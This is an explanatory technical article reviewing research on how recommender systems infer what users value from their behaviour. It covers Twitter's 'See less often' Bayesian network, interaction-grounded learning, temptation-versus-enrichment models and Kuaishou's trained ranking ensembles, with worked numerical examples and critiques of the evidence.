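Most of the zeros in the naive Bayes column were negative numbers, which cannot be probabilities, before the researchers raised them to zero. An appendix in the authors' own copy lists the originals, including −1.194 for clicking and −99.74 for opting out. If half of all notifications are unvalued and only those draw presses, the press rate on unvalued notifications is twice the overall rate. Any behaviour with a press rate higher than that then appears to be more than 100% unvalued, which makes its probability of being valued negative. The figure for clicking implies a press rate about 4.4 times the overall rate, and the figure for opting out implies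 one about 200 times the overall rate. Clicks and presses go together partly because both require the user to be in the notifications tab.

The second network corrects for the tab but still produces strange results. The probability of value is 0.5 before any behaviour is observed, and eight of the twelve behaviours other than opting out lower it. Lingering on a tweet for more than 20 seconds lowers it to 0.296. The researchers found that users were more likely to press "See less often" after clicking or opening a notification, probably because they needed to see more before judging it. The second network had no link for this effect, so the extra presses lowered its estimate of the value of clicked notifications. This is the same mistake as assuming a press rate of 10% in the invented example when the true rate is 20%. It also affected the estimates for everything a user does after a click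 or an open, including lingering, watching and following links.

In the full network, every behaviour except opting out raises the probability above 0.5, and liking and retweeting count for more than clicking or watching a video. Milli and colleagues had expected both results, but they had also used those expectations to reject the second network. The full network's agreement with the expectations is therefore weaker evidence than if the researchers had fixed the diagram in advance.

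### What a weighted sum leaves out

The Twitter model also learned, without anyone specifying it, that high active minutes are evidence of value after a user opens a notification from the home screen, but not after a user clicks in the notifications tab. Opening alone gave a probability of value of 0.685, which rose to 0.906 when high active minutes followed. Clicking alone gave 0.652, and high active minutes did not raise it (0.641). A user who opens a notification from the home screen enters the app because of it, so the notification is plausibly responsible for some of the time that follows, whereas a user who clicks in the tab was already in the app.

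A plain weighted sum can't express this, because it has one weight for active minutes and adds the same amount per minute however the user arrived. Employees could define "active minutes after opening" as a separate behaviour with its own weight, but they would first have to think of it. The 13 behaviours in the table form 78 pairs, and employees would have to consider which of them deserve a term.

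The other argument is that weights go out of date. Milli and colleagues give the example of Twitter making videos play automatically. Watching a video had presumably meant that the user chose to watch it, but after the change it often meant only that the user had scrolled past. A hand-set weight on watching would have stayed the same until an employee noticed. The model can be refitted to new data at any time. If people now "watch" many videos they don't value, they should press the button on more of them, and the inferred value of watching should fall.

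If angry reactions did tend to accompany unwanted posts, a model with a good anchor might have led Facebook to stop counting anger as approval much sooner. But such a model can also get the sign of a behaviour wrong. The second network in the Twitter study counted clicks against an item, and the researchers noticed only because they already believed that clicks should count in its favour.

Milli and colleagues acknowledge that refitting helps only while the anchor and the network stay valid. If Twitter moved "See less often" to a more prominent place, people might press it more casually, and a press would no longer mean what the model assumes. This would alter the inferred value of many other behaviours at once, whereas auto-play changed the meaning of only one.

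### What people still have to choose

Value inference spares designers from deciding how many likes a reply is worth, but it requires them to choose the anchor, draw the network, set the assumed shares of valued items, and find a way to estimate how the anchor's parents relate to value.

#### The anchor

The meaning of "value" in the model depends mostly on the anchor, which can be positive or negative. Designers set P(V = 1 | A = 1) close to 1 for a positive anchor and close to 0 for a negative one. Milli and colleagues later used Facebook's "love" reaction as a simplified positive anchor. A like on Twitter is a less suitable anchor than it might seem, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

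"See less often" is ambiguous too. In the user study *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 participants reported marking posts "Not interested" to tell the algorithm that they did not want similar content in future. A person can want this and still be glad to have seen the original post. For example, someone might welcome a notification about a friend's new job but want fewer notifications about that friend.

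Even a few such presses matter. Suppose, in the invented example, that users also press the button on 1% of the items they value. The unvalued share of clicked items then falls from 30% to 22%, because valued items are so common that even this low press rate produces about a quarter of all presses.

Presses are also scarce. On one video service, 60% of users reported at most one in 1,000 videos they saw, and more than 95% at most one in 100, according to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025). This may be partly because the reporting options took several steps to reach and many users simply skip videos they dislike. With only 30 presses on 1,000 clicked items, chance could easily have produced 25 or 35, which would put the unvalued share anywhere from 25% to 35%. The problem is worse for rare behaviours. Quoting gets a probability of 1.0 in all three Twitter networks, which is what the formula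 gives when no quoted notification in the data also drew a press. A few presses in a longer sample could lower it.

#### The network

Rohin Shah reviewed the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI research. He liked it but doubted the diagram. If the diagram leaves out a dependency between two behaviours, the inferences can be badly wrong, as the second network showed. Shah also thought that the full network probably treats a like and a retweet as separate evidence, though the combination might mean more than the two added together.

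Adding arrows between ordinary behaviours would fix that, and a platform has enough data to support many more of them. Adding arrows into the anchor is harder, because each new parent needs a separate estimate of how often it occurs on valued and unvalued items, and that estimate can't come from the logs or the anchor. The designers therefore have to decide which behaviours make a press more likely, and they have a reason to keep the list short.

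#### The priors and the rough estimate

Milli and colleagues say that their assumption that users value half of notifications matters little, because changing the share only rescales the results. That holds for naive Bayes, where a different share changes the probabilities but leaves the behaviours in the same order. The full network needs further assumptions that matter more.

In the model, calculating the press rate on unvalued notifications that users clicked requires an estimate of how often users click on notifications they don't value. The researchers made this estimate by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with notifications that its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, and that a user who values a notification is equally likely to click on it in either group.

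Suppose, with invented numbers, that users click 7% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones. If no random notification is valued, the click rate on unvalued notifications is 7%. Half of the chosen notifications are valued, so the click rate on those must be 13% to bring the average to 10%. Valued notifications then account for 13 of every 20 clicks on chosen notifications, so a click on one implies value with probability 0.65.

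That is very close to the 0.652 in the table, and the calculation did not use presses. Clicking is a parent of the anchor in the full network, so the designers specified its relation to value. The anchor then helps the model infer how retweets, replies and the other behaviors relate to value. The figure for clicks, which improved so much between the second network and the full one, therefore depends on the comparison of random and chosen notifications and on the shares assumed for each.

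Those shares are hard to defend precisely, because users probably valued some of the random notifications. If they valued 20% of them, the same click rates would imply that users clicked 15% of the notifications they valued and 5% of those they didn't. The probability that a user valued a notification they clicked would then rise from 0.65 to 0.75.

A bigger problem is that an algorithm may raise clicks without raising value. Suppose Twitter's algorithm chose notifications with teasing headlines, so that users clicked 14% of the chosen ones instead of 10%. With the original shares, the method would put the value of a click at 0.75. It would treat clickbait as proof that clicks are a sign of value, which is close to the error the approach is meant to correct. Milli and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend the comparison only for a rough estimate.

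### Evidence from use

Milli and colleagues report no online test in which Twitter ranked anything by inferred value. They deliberately left out engagement metrics, arguing that a measure meant to differ from engagement can't be judged by whether it raises engagement. They list five kinds of evidence for judging a measure but supply only one, which is whether the behaviours relate to value in the expected ways. Their objection to engagement metrics is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out an A/B test that asks users which notifications they valued. Without such a test, the study can't show that people would have preferred notifications ranked by inferred value.

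*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google model that has been tested online. It is for YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos, and it also treats behaviours as imperfect measurements of something hidden, but with three hidden variables instead of one. The first reflects how much of a video the user watches, the second how likely the user is to respond actively, and the third whether the response is favourable. If two viewers watch to the end and one presses "like" while the other presses "dislike", they look much the same on the first two variables and differ clearly only on the third.

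Satisfaction surveys and explicit negative feedback together fix which end of the third variable is good, so the model has no single anchor. The designers also chose which hidden variables could influence the prediction of each behaviour, so that watching informs the first variable, and likes and dislikes inform the other two. Halpern and colleagues had found that such guidance can be necessary. As their clinical model fitted the records better, its predictions got worse, because the hidden variables had drifted away from the conditions they were supposed to represent. Adding a training term that tied the variables back to the anchors solved this. Chang and colleagues checked for a similar problem by training their model from scratch three times. Each time, liked videos and videos with explicit negative feedback differed most on the third variable, by 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations.

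Unlike the Twitter model, Google's model estimates the hidden variables from the information available when the system ranks the videos, before the user has done anything. It replaced a ranking stage that predicted each behaviour separately and then combined the predictions. In a 14-day A/B test, it raised the company's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, with no notable change in the metrics that Google monitors for harm.

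This is good evidence that a large platform can rank with a hidden-value model, but it is less clear that inferring value caused the gain. Chang and colleagues do not define the enjoyment measure. The test compared the two systems as a whole, and the new one also corrects for video length, since half a minute of watching means something different for a 30-second video than for a three-minute one. People also still shaped the final score. The designers left out the second hidden variable because they reasoned that a tendency to respond does not indicate whether the user liked the video, and they fed the result into a ranking formula.

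The offline results show how much a like depends on the person giving it. One part of Google's model uses only the video's length, the session and the user's general habits, while the other uses the hidden variables. At predicting likes, the first part scored 0.186 and the second 0.072, where 1 is perfect prediction, but together they scored 0.319. The hidden variables were far more useful for predicting likes when the model also accounted for how readily the user gives them. The Twitter network has no variable for the user, so it treats a like from someone who likes everything the same as one from someone who almost never likes anything.

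## Learning what each user's behaviour means

Hand-set weights share this weakness of the Twitter model. Platforms predict each user's behaviour separately, but they usually give a like the same weight for everyone. That does little harm when people differ only in how often they act. If someone likes nearly everything, the predicted chance of a like is high for every post, so it adds about the same amount to every score and barely changes the order of that person's feed. A shared weight does harm when the same action has opposite meanings for different people. Some people comment to praise a post and others to argue with it. A positive weight on comments then fills the second group's feeds with posts that annoy them, and a negative weight would hide posts the first group enjoys.

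In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) argue that any single mapping from behaviour to satisfaction is wrong. They cite studies in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones, and men were more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube. These studies show that people differ in how often they act, but they are weaker evidence that the same act means different things for different people. A more relevant study found that online news readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

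### How behaviour can reveal a hidden reward

Interaction-grounded learning, which Tengyang Xie and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a way to learn from feedback whose meaning nobody has specified. In a recommender, the system sees a user x, shows an item a and observes a behaviour y. The reward r, which corresponds to value, is the user's satisfaction with the item. The system tries to pick items that make r high, but never observes it.

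This is impossible without some assumption that links behaviour to the reward. The 2021 version assumed that everyone expresses satisfaction in the same way about every item. A 2022 version let the expression vary with the item but not with the user. Maghakian and colleagues reverse this and assume that each user has their own habits but applies them to all content:

P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | x, r)

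Under this assumption, an item can affect what a user does only by satisfying or failing to satisfy them. So if a behaviour helps predict which item the user saw, it must carry information about satisfaction. The method trains a model to predict the item from the user and the behaviour. Maghakian and colleagues call this inverse kinematics, after the robotics technique of working out a movement from the position it produced.

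Suppose a system shows a user one of ten items at random, and the user would be satisfied with two of them. This user reshares whatever satisfies them and ignores the rest. Before the user responds, each item has a probability of 0.1 of being the one shown. After a reshare, the two satisfying items have a probability of 0.5 each. If the user does nothing, the other eight have a probability of 0.125 each. A second user reshares everything, so a reshare leaves all ten items at 0.1 and gives no information about which one was shown.

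The method infers a reward when the behaviour more than doubles an item's probability, which here means raising it above 0.2. The factor of two comes from assuming that users are indifferent to more than half of what they would see at random. If the user was indifferent on this occasion, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | x, y) = P(r = 0 | x, a) × P(a | x) / P(r = 0 | x)

The first term on the right is at most 1 and the denominator is more than one half, so the result is less than 2 × P(a | x). A larger value rules out indifference. The argument also requires that each user's behaviour always reveals their state, so that nobody reshares by accident.

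The inference can reverse if users are not mostly indifferent. If the first user is satisfied with six of the ten items, a reshare gives each of those six a probability of 0.17, which is below the threshold, while doing nothing gives each of the other four 0.25. The method would then treat doing nothing as a sign of satisfaction and a reshare as a sign of indifference. This could matter on a feed, where the retrieval step has already removed most of what the user would ignore.

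The independence assumption can fail too. Suppose two of the ten items are videos, and the user taps "play" on every video but likes neither. A tap raises each video's probability to 0.5, so the method counts the tap as satisfaction, although it only shows that the item was a video. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can depend on content in practice, but say that allowing this without restriction would make the problem intractable.

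### Telling satisfaction from dislike

A behaviour that identifies an item may mean that the user loved or hated it. When Maghakian and colleagues first tried the method with two states, satisfied and not satisfied, on production data, it sometimes optimised for obviously negative feedback. They therefore use three states: satisfied (1), indifferent (0) and dissatisfied (−1).

Separating the two extremes takes an extra signal that users never give when satisfied and sometimes give when dissatisfied, such as a dislike. This "definitely negative" signal resembles the anchor in the Twitter model, and people have to choose it. The algorithm then repeats these steps, where K is the number of items it could show:

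1. Show the user an item, record the probability with which the system chose it, and observe the behaviour.
2. Estimate from the user and the behaviour how probable it is that this was the item shown. The training data are reweighted as if the system had picked items uniformly at random, because a good recommender makes satisfaction too common for the threshold to work.
3. If the estimate is no more than 2/K, set the reward to 0.
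4. If it is higher and the behaviour is not definitely negative, set the reward to 1.
5. If it is higher and the behaviour is definitely negative, set the reward to −1/α, where α is the assumed share of dissatisfied users who give the signal.
6. Train the recommender on this reward as if someone had measured it, and train the guessing model on the item actually shown.

Dividing by α makes up for the dissatisfied users who never press the dislike button. Suppose a user dislikes one unwanted item in five and skips the other four. With α at 0.2, the dislike counts as −1/0.2, or −5, and each skip counts as +1 if it passes the threshold. If all four skips pass, unwanted items average −0.2, so the system learns to avoid them. In a simulation with these proportions, the algorithm learned users' preferences, and rarer dislikes only slowed the learning.

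But α is the same for every user. With α still at 0.2, a user who presses dislike on only one unwanted item in 20 produces one −5 and nineteen +1s. The average is +0.7, so the system learns to show that person more of what they don't want. The method is designed for people who communicate differently, but it still relies on them using the dislike button about equally often.

### Results on simulated and logged data

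Maghakian and colleagues first tested whether the method could separate communication styles. Using a standard dataset for classifying forest cover, they simulated 100 users who responded to right and wrong answers with a vocabulary of 100 words. Half of the users gave the words the opposite meanings from the other half. The method sorted both the users and the words into the correct two groups.

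The second experiment used 2016 posts from the Facebook pages of ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and the New York Times, and treated each outlet's readers as one type of user. Two baselines imitated stages of Facebook's ranking, one by rewarding emoji reactions and the other by rewarding comments. The personalised method used the angry reaction as its definitely negative signal.

The baselines' results differed sharply between groups. Rewarding comments worked for CBS readers but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC, Fox News and the New York Times. Rewarding emoji reactions maximised dissatisfaction for readers of CBS and CNN, who in the simulation often used emojis to express it. The personalised method did well for all five groups.

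The simulation shows how one rule can serve some audiences and fail others, but it is weak evidence about real readers. The researchers set the users' "true" satisfaction themselves, partly from statistics on the same reactions, and the simulated users followed fixed probabilities. Each baseline also rewarded only one kind of behaviour, whereas Facebook combined many. And a reader angry at the events in a good news report may be glad to have read it.

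The third experiment used millions of logged interactions from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The existing system optimised a reward that engineers built by hand from several signals. The table gives each version's results relative to that system, with 95% intervals.

| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |
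| Two states | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |

The two-state version raised dislikes by about a third. The three-state version matched the hand-built reward, since all three of its intervals include 1. Maghakian and colleagues say in their discussion that it "outperforms" the hand-built reward, but in their table they describe the two as equivalent. Matching the hand-built reward is still useful, because the method had no access to the engineers' formula and could spare a company much of the trial and error of designing one.

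In a separate comparison, a system that optimised clicks alone scored 0.979 for clicks, 0.959 for likes and 1.311 for dislikes, while the three-state version scored 1.010, 1.026 and 0.918. The click-only system did worse on all three measures, including clicks. No one asked the users whether they were satisfied, so the evidence is limited to clicks, likes and dislikes, whose meaning is in question.

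In all of these experiments each user gave feedback only once, so the method learned how behaviour relates to satisfaction for users with similar recorded features, but could not learn an individual's habits from their history.

### What the theory guarantees

Maghakian and colleagues did not prove that their algorithm would learn to recommend well. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave the first such proof, for modified algorithms, in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*. They measure regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best item. Regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

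The proof keeps the independence assumption and adds others. The models that the system can learn must include the true reward function and a decoder that recovers the reward perfectly from the user and the behaviour. For every user, the expected rewards of the K items must add up to less than K/2, and at least one item must be clearly good. The algorithms must also show items at random for a while, which on a real feed means showing people things they probably don't want.

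With a sharp cut-off on the estimated probability, a tiny error in the estimate can flip the inferred reward from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues replace the cut-off with a ramp, which gives the correct reward for the best item but may underestimate the reward of other items. They tested this on handwritten digits. If the system identified a digit correctly, they showed it an image of the next digit up, and if not, the next digit down. They never told it which response meant success. The better of their two algorithms reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with the cut-off, a small difference given that results varied by about four percentage points between runs.

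*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to interactions with several steps, such as a booking assistant that asks a question before it makes a reservation. The user gives feedback only at the end. Regret now grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average loss takes about 16 times as many rounds. The feedback may depend on the user, the final situation and the reward, but not on the earlier steps or the last action.

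Some conversations end in situations where every available action is equally good or bad. Feedback can't show how good such a situation is, so the designers have to supply its value. In a simulation that reversed the meaning of feedback for 30% of episodes, the average reward approached 0.7, where the best possible was 0.729. On restaurant and film bookings, where a language model wrote the wrong options, the average reward reached 0.95 out of 1.

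Both proofs cover a reward with two states. Neither covers the three-state version, which is the one that worked on the image recommender.

### Inferring rewards from what people choose

Inverse reinforcement learning uses people's choices instead of their reactions. It assumes the user is pursuing a goal and looks for the reward function that best explains their sequence of actions. In *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2017) applied it to 4,694 visitor sessions at an archaeological museum, where visitors could explore eight topics with three objects each. They assumed that a visitor's reward was a weighted sum of 14 features, covering the topic, the object's position and the time spent, and fitted the weights separately for adults and children.

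Food had the highest weight in both groups, at 1.36 for adults and 1.50 for children. Architecture's weight was −0.71 for adults and 0.27 for children. For children, the first object in each topic had a weight of 0.94, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the other two, while adults' weights for the three were nearly equal. Li and colleagues suggest that most children looked only at the first objects.

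The method assumes that people choose what is rewarding to them, and it cannot detect when they don't. Someone who keeps opening posts that make them miserable would appear to find those posts rewarding, and the fitted reward would explain their behaviour very well. Even in the museum, a high weight on the first object may reflect where it was rather than how much children enjoyed it. Li and colleagues do not compare the weights with anything the visitors said.

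*GraphRAG-IRL* (2026) makes the same assumption, treating a user's past interactions as demonstrations of their preferences. It combines inverse reinforcement learning with a language model that reorders the results. Its task is to pick out the next item the user will engage with from a set of randomly chosen alternatives, which a system can do perfectly while still recommending things people regret.

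### Separating temptation from lasting benefit

Other models assume that people may choose against their own interests. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a user with an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, which psychologists call System 1 and System 2. Either side can keep the user scrolling, and a platform that measures only session length can't tell which one did. If it optimises for long sessions, it may cater to the impulsive side until the user quits the platform.

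#### Return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look for the missing information in when people come back. They assume that a tempting session makes the user likely to return soon, while a useful one has a weaker but longer-lasting effect. The rate at which a user opens the app is

rate = μ + Σ (m × β₁ × e^(−β₁s) + u × β₂ × e^(−β₂s))

The sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. A session causes m extra visits through temptation and u through usefulness, and both depend on which items the user saw. The constant μ covers visits that no earlier session caused. Temptation fades at rate β₁ and usefulness at the slower rate β₂. In most of the experiments, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1. If time is in days, temptation falls to 2% of its initial effect after one day, and usefulness to 37%.

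Agarwal and colleagues prove that the timing of visits is enough to recover both what tempts a user and what helps them, if the two effects fade at different rates. When the rates were equal in their simulations, the estimates of both effects were very poor. A strong habit is a worse problem, because the model treats the slower-fading effect as usefulness and would mislabel a compulsion to check the app that outlasts any benefit from its content. Agarwal and colleagues do not model long-term addiction. Their proof also assumes that what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before, whereas real feeds draw on the user's history.

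All the tests used synthetic data generated from the model itself. In these tests, ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible utility, while optimising engagement achieved only about half as much once temptation and usefulness diverged even slightly.

The model also needs a lot of data, because it fits each user separately. The test of different fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions, all from one simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling users who behave alike, but that gives everyone in the pool the same mapping, at least at first.

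#### Ratings and choices

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, compare what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. Each item has an enrichment u, which is what it is really worth to the user, and a temptation v. Both affect choices and ratings, in different proportions:

choice score = c × u + (1 − c) × v

rating score = f × u + (1 − f) × v

The crucial assumption is that f is larger than c, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. Suppose c is 0.25 and f is 0.75, which are typical values in the simulations. An item with a choice score of 0.7 and a rating score of 0.4 then has an enrichment of 0.25 and a temptation of 0.85. If f equalled c, the two equations would have the same right-hand side and could not separate u from v. The estimates also depend on the size of the gap between f and c. If f were 0.5, the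 same scores would imply an enrichment of −0.2.

Knowing the enrichment is not enough to recommend well, because people may ignore a worthy recommendation. One of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight. The best recommendation therefore depends on what the user would otherwise do. If the alternative is online gambling, a fairly good video that the user will watch is better than an excellent one that they won't. If the alternative is revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be something too dull to keep the student on the platform.

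Anwar and colleagues prove that, if the platform knows everything except which alternative is available at the moment, it should always recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting the enrichment of the alternative if the user turns the item down. In practice, the platform would have to estimate these quantities and survey users about how enriching their lives are off the platform.

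In simulations with 1,000 users, this strategy beat rankings based on ratings, clicks, enrichment alone or temptation alone. It also did best on film ratings from the website MovieLens. Those data don't record what users were offered and turned down, so the researchers simulated the choices. They also assumed that ratings reflected enrichment only, fitted their model, and treated the fitted model as the truth when comparing strategies. The comparison therefore can't show whether people weigh enrichment more heavily when they rate.

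Anwar and colleagues say their results suit YouTube and Netflix better than X or Facebook. On a social feed, seeing a post is nearly the same as consuming it, so there is hardly a separate choice to compare with a rating.

### Reviewing a mapping that differs by user

Personalised meanings make the objective harder to inspect. Li and colleagues could print their reward function as a table with one row for adults and one for children, and a curator could question the weight on architecture. A table with a separate row for each of a hundred million users would be too long for anyone to read. Pinterest varies its weights by request, but it can still record them. Maghakian and colleagues' method has no such weights, because it sets the reward for a like by comparing a model's prediction about the item with a threshold, and the prediction depends on the user.

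Facebook employees could object to counting an angry reaction as five likes. In a personalised system, the same reaction might count as approval from one reader and disapproval from another. Staff could compute averages for groups they thought to check, such as Fox News readers, but an average can hide opposite errors within a group. The system might also learn to discount clicks from older users because they click so often. With hand-set weights, an employee would have to write that rule down, and a colleague could then object to it.

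## Replacing the formula with a trained model

Kuaishou has gone further than most companies in using a neural network for the combining step. Its old formula passed each predicted behaviour through a simple function and multiplied the results, and engineers tuned it by watching online metrics. He, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe its replacement, EMER, in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*. They acknowledge that formulas need few resources and are flexible and easy to interpret, but say they adapt poorly to differences between users and between kinds of content. In their data, adjusted for how active people are, new users follow accounts more than twice as often as the most active users. Viewers who enjoy a film clip tend to watch for longer, while those who enjoy a music video tend to like or save it.

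A network can learn such patterns without an engineer writing a rule for each one. It might give a likely follow less weight when the user is new, or a likely "like" more weight when the video is music, neither of which a plain weighted sum can do.

### How EMER compares videos

EMER takes in all the candidate videos for a request at once, about 500 of them. For each video, it receives the predicted behaviours and the video's rank on each, divided by the number of candidates. A video that ranks 50th of 500 on predicted likes gets 0.1. A transformer then scores the whole set, so each video's score can depend on the others. X built its prediction network to prevent this dependence. Kuaishou allows it because ranking involves comparing candidates. A 6% chance of a like may be the highest in one request and mediocre in the next.

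The team tested a version that scored each video alone. Compared with the old formula, it increased time spent in the app by 1.09% but reduced likes by 1.74%, whereas the version that compares candidates increased time spent by 1.39% and likes by 0.44%. However, comparing candidates makes a video's score depend on which other videos the retrieval step supplies. The same video can therefore get different scores for the same user, which makes its ranking harder to explain.

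### A loss function in place of a satisfaction label

Engineers train a network to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's output is. Logs don't record how satisfied a user was, so EMER's designers built a substitute from two parts.

The first part uses what people did. It takes two videos from the same request and treats one as better if the user responded to it in more positive ways. A video that the user liked and shared beats one they only liked, which beats one they ignored. Negative feedback counts against a video. If video i is better than video j, and their scores are sᵢ and sⱼ, the loss for the pair is

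loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))))

This is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the better video scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Comparing videos within a request removes some of the effect of people's habits, such as liking nearly everything. But counting positive responses is also a weighting that people chose. It treats a like and a share as equally good evidence, much as Dawes's equal weights would, and it counts an angry comment in a video's favour.

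The second part uses the predictions, because users never see most of the 500 candidates and do nothing about most of those they do see. For each predicted behaviour, it pushes the final order towards the order that the prediction alone would give. These orders conflict, so each behaviour's loss has a weight, which the system sets for every request:

weight = previous model's ranking quality / current model's ranking quality

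If quality on likes falls from 0.60 to 0.57, the weight on likes becomes 1.05, and likes count for more in training. If quality rises to 0.63, the weight drops to 0.95. When the team used fixed weights instead, comments fell by 7.4% and shares by 8.1% compared with the old formula. No set of weights the team tuned by hand did as well as the automatic ones.

The automatic weights keep any behaviour from falling behind, but they don't determine how much each one should count. That now depends largely on which predictions are included. He and colleagues evaluate eight. Four concern watching (watch time and the chances of an effective, long or complete view), and four concern liking, following, commenting and sharing. If the loss uses the same eight with weights near 1, half of its terms concern watching. Adding a fifth measure of watching would raise that share without anyone changing a weight.

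### EMER's results

The team judged rankings offline with AUC (area under the curve). For likes, this is the probability that a randomly chosen video the user liked ranks above a randomly chosen one they didn't. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. If a user likes the first and third of five videos, there are six pairs of one liked and one unliked video. The liked video ranks higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Kuaishou computes this for each user and averages the results, giving more weight to users who saw more videos.

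Early versions of EMER that ranked better offline on both watch time and interactions increased watch time when they went live but reduced interactions, because longer videos left users less time to interact with other videos. In the team's example, a user has 20 seconds. One video lasts 20 seconds and has a 0.8 chance of an interaction, another lasts 10 seconds with a chance of 0.7, and a third lasts 5 seconds with a chance of 0.4. Ranking by probability fills the session with the first video and yields 0.8 expected interactions, while ranking by probability per second puts the two shorter videos first and yields at least 1.1. The team therefore divided each predicted interaction by predicted watch time before training on it.

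| | Old formula | EMER, trained on interactions per video | EMER, trained on interactions per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline AUC, likes per video | 0.556 | 0.678 | 0.706 |
| Offline AUC, likes per unit of time | 0.555 | 0.516 | 0.567 |
| Likes in the A/B test, against the formula | – | −1.65% | +0.44% |
| Shares in the A/B test, against the formula | – | −10.83% | +0.33% |

The middle column shows how badly a trained ranker can go wrong while its offline score improves. Even the corrected test only measures how well the final order agrees with the predictions that the loss trains EMER to match. A high score means that the network matches these predictions better than the formula did, but viewers may not be happier.

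The A/B tests on two main parts of the app are better evidence, at least about behaviour.

| Change against the old formula | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +1.39% | +1.20% |
| Seven-day user lifetime (a retention measure) | +0.196% | +0.133% |
| Watch time | +1.54% | +2.28% |
| Likes | +0.44% | −0.27% |
| Comments | +0.70% | +0.64% |
| Shares | +0.33% | +1.04% |

These gains are large for a mature app, and they came from changing only how Kuaishou combines its predictions. But they are gains in the company's target metrics, not in measured user value.

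### Training for every behaviour at once

If AUC is the measure of a good ranking, a natural step is to train the combining model on AUC itself. Xia, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System*, do this for Kuaishou's live-stream shopping with a model called HarmonRank. They use an older formula that computes AUC from positions instead of pairs. Number the items from the bottom of the ranking up, and let R be the sum of the positions of the n items that drew the behaviour. With m other items,

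AUC = (R − n(n + 1)/2) / (n × m)

In the example with five videos, the liked ones are in positions 5 and 3, so R is 8, and (8 − 3)/6 again gives 0.83. Only R depends on the ranking, so raising R raises AUC. But a small change in a score usually leaves every position unchanged, so training has no signal for which way to adjust the score. Xia and colleagues therefore replace the exact positions with a smooth approximation that responds to small changes. They then add up the AUCs for all the behaviours and train the network to maximise the total.

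The main competing method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out scores, receives the AUC total as a reward and adjusts towards scores that raise it. This method also aims to increase AUC, but its feedback is noisy because the model has to find out by trial and error which changes help. The table gives the AUC totals for five behaviours on two datasets. A random order would score 2.5 and a perfect ranking 5.

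| Method | Public video data | Kuaishou shopping data |
|---|---|---|
| Predict each behaviour separately from one score | 3.647 | 3.668 |
| Merge the behaviours into one label | 3.831 | 3.688 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.907 | 3.747 |
| HarmonRank | 3.919 | 3.752 |

HarmonRank's lead over reinforcement learning is small, though the paper calls it a large margin. On the public data, its AUC averages 0.784 per behaviour, against 0.781 for reinforcement learning. With only three behaviours, the gap on the same data was much wider, with AUC totals of 2.462 and 2.249. In a five-day live test, HarmonRank raised purchases by 2.6% and comments by 3.0% over the model then in use, while the reinforcement learner raised purchases by 1.5% and lowered comments by 0.3%. HarmonRank also handled rare behaviours well. When the researchers removed 99% of the purchases from the training data, its AUC total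 fell by 1.3%, compared with 9.8% for the model that predicts each behaviour separately.

Xia and colleagues gave every behaviour a weight of 1 in that total, so a purchase counts as much as a comment. They did this to make the comparison between methods fair. When they changed the weights, the model got better at ranking for some behaviours and worse for others. A shop that cares more about purchases still has to decide how much extra weight to give them.

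### Where the weights went

Kuaishou's live-streaming service shows how the weights can move from the formula into the training process. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Pantheon*, explain that engineers used to search for the formula's settings by computer, but the search needed its own target. In a simplified example, the target is twice the AUC for clicks plus five times the AUC for long views, where the 2 and the 5 come from expert judgement. Pantheon replaces the formula with a network that produces one score and compares it with every behaviour in the log:

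loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

where each L is the error in using that one score to predict one behaviour. This is a weighted sum again, though of training errors instead of predictions. Cao and colleagues prove that training with any positive weights leads to a model that no nearby alternative improves on for one behaviour without getting worse on another. Many models meet that condition, and the ratios between the weights determine which one the company gets.

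To find weights automatically, the team runs a challenger model alongside the current one. If the challenger has a higher AUC on every behaviour, it replaces the current model. Otherwise the system slightly raises the weight of the behaviour with the largest gap and tries again. A big improvement in gifts therefore can't make up for a slight loss in clicks. This rule is as much a judgement about priorities as the old weights of 2 and 5 were.

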